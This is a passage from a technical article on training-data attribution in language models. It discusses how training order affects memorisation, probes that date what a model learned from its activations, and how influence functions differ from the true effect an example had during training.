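Continual learning creates a further problem, because the p-value is exact only if the developer shuffled the data. If a company trains on one product's data and then on another's, the later data may be easier to predict, in which case even an independent model would show a correlation. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only texts within a phase of training whose data were shuffled. This makes the test valid again, but it then can't be used to study differences between phases, which are often what one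 wants to know about in continual learning.

### Why an earlier study found no effect of order

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced the Pythia models and used them to test whether training order affects memorisation. They expected the models to memorise later data more. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They compared the number of memorised sequences per batch with a Poisson distribution, which the counts would follow if memorised sequences occurred at random at a constant rate. The fit was extremely good for the largest model, and they concluded that order has little impact on memorisation.

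The two results are compatible because they use different measures. A text counts as exactly reproduced only if the model's top choice is right for all 32 tokens, so if later texts are very slightly more probable, few of them will cross that threshold. The rank correlation, however, uses small differences in every text.

A good Poisson fit also doesn't rule out a small trend. Suppose the share of memorised sequences rises steadily from 1% at the start of training to 1.05% at the end. In batches of 512 sequences, the expected count rises from 5.12 to 5.38, while the counts vary randomly between batches with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The distribution of counts over all the batches would look almost perfectly Poisson, but over the whole of Pythia's training, the correlation between count and batch number would be more than 17 standard errors from zero.

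Repetition probably matters as well. A passage that a model can reproduce word for word may have occurred many times in the data, in which case the position of one copy is a poor guide to when the model last trained on the others. This would also fit the Hubble experiment, where researchers controlled the position of every copy and found that position mattered.

Biderman and colleagues concluded that developers can't prevent memorisation of sensitive text just by placing it at the beginning or end of training. That may well be true of naturally occurring text with scattered copies, but their result doesn't show that order leaves no trace in the final model, or that early and late examples have the same influence.

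### Signs of recency in the model's activations

One can also examine a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a text, instead of its probabilities. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on six datasets in succession, with five passes over each. The datasets contained questions and answers about famous people, but random aliases replaced the names so that pretraining gave no clue to the answers. They then asked the model a new kind of question about every alias, such as what it meant, and recorded the activations.

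They averaged the activations for the aliases from each stage and projected the six averages onto a plane. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line, in the order of training. The lines from four separate fine-tuning runs, with different aliases and test questions, were roughly parallel. To test whether individual aliases could be classified by stage, they trained linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. A probe could tell aliases of the first stage from those of the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones.

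Several controls make it unlikely that the probes relied on an accidental difference between the datasets. Probes did no better than chance when the model had trained on all the data mixed together from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned at all, or when the researchers shuffled the stage labels. For a simpler run with two stages, the researchers also selected subsets in which the stages matched in activation size or in measures of the model's confidence. At most token positions, the probes did about as well on these subsets as on random ones of the same size. The effect also appeared when the model saw each training text only once, and in models from the Qwen family.

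The signal seems to reflect when the model was last trained on an alias rather than when it was first trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained again on one of the old datasets, its average moved to the most recent end of the line. But recency can't be the whole explanation. Training on one stage for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average towards that end, so a frequently repeated early subject could look recent. After 30 further passes over all the data mixed together, when every dataset was equally recent, a probe could still distinguish the first stage from the last with about 63% accuracy.

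The experiment most relevant to data attribution tested whether a probe could tell in which of two training stages a particular question had appeared. The researchers put every alias in both stages but used different questions about it in each. The probe was only about 60% accurate, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. The activations therefore reveal much more about when the model learned about a subject than about when it saw a particular text.

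To train such a probe, an investigator needs some examples whose stage they know. Someone without the training records could perhaps fine-tune the model on two new datasets and use the direction between them to date what the model learned earlier. This might work because the direction from the fifth stage to the sixth was enough to put the earlier four in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that pretraining order might be recoverable this way, but they didn't test it. Facts in a pretraining corpus differ greatly in frequency, which could easily distort the result.

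Even an accurate date would not show how much an example affected a belief. Suppose a probe could show that a model last trained on texts about Nur-Sultan long ago and on texts about Astana recently. That would help explain why the model now prefers Astana, but it would not show how much stronger the preference would be without the early texts. Estimating that requires knowing how the later texts changed the effect of the early ones.

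### What influence functions measure at the final weights

An influence function can score each example using only the final weights and the unordered data, but the scores can be wrong, as the Nur-Sultan case shows. A model trained on 100 affirmations and then 130 denials gives the claim a probability of about 0.10. Because affirmations are now less probable than denials, the gradient of an affirmation is about nine times as large as that of a denial. The table compares the influence scores with how much removing a text actually changes the final log odds.

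| Text removed | True effect | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| One early affirmation | −0.0012 | −0.043 |
| One late denial | +0.010 | +0.005 |

The influence function scores an early affirmation at about 37 times its true effect and a late denial at about half its true effect. This reverses their ranking. The denial actually has about nine times the effect of the affirmation, but its score is only about a ninth of the affirmation's score. Adding a damping term to the Hessian wouldn't help, because in a model with one weight it rescales every score by the same factor.

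Wei and colleagues argue that such scores are better understood as answers to a different question. Without access to the training process, they see no clear way to measure what an example contributed in the past, so they propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to it. Their standard is further training. One continues training the final model on the whole dataset $D$, and separately on the dataset without example $i$, and compares the results:

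$$a_i^*=\mathbb E\Big[f\big(q,\theta^f+\Delta\theta(D\setminus\{z_i\})\big)-f\big(q,\theta^f+\Delta\theta(D)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^f$ stands for the final weights, $\Delta\theta$ for the change due to further training, and the average is over random choices such as batch order. Comparing with further training on the whole dataset matters because a model that hasn't converged will keep changing even if no example is left out.

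For a small amount of further training, common attribution methods follow from this definition. If one approximates the loss by a straight line around the final weights, the score is proportional to the dot product of the query gradient and the example's gradient, as in a version of TracIn that uses only the last checkpoint. If one includes the curvature, the result is an influence function with an extra term:

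$$\hat a_i=\nabla f^{\top}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big(\nabla L(z_i)+\nabla^2L(z_i)\,\widehat{\Delta\theta}(D)\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss rather than the average loss, $\lambda$ is the damping term, and all derivatives are taken at the final weights. The extra term accounts for how the example's gradient will change as further training moves the weights. At a minimum, further training doesn't move the weights, so the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

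The scores in the table look strange because they measure how much training on each text would change the model now, not how much it changed the model the first time.

Wei and colleagues compared the estimates of eight methods with the results of actual further training on tabular, image and text data. The methods that don't use curvature were sometimes very accurate at first but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were more stable, but never as accurate as the simpler methods at their best. Existing methods therefore have trouble estimating even the model's present sensitivity.

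These methods also need the training data. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids a separate pass over the training set by saving compressed gradients during training, as data value embedding does, so someone who receives only the finished model can't use it.

A perfect estimate of how an example affects further training can still be wrong about how it affected the original training. With one target-1 example and one target-0 example, further training until convergence takes the weight to 0.5. Without the target-1 example, it takes the weight to 0. The measured effect of the target-1 example is therefore 0.5, whichever order the model originally trained in. If the weight started at 0, the example's actual effect was 0.25 if it came first and 0.5 if it came last.
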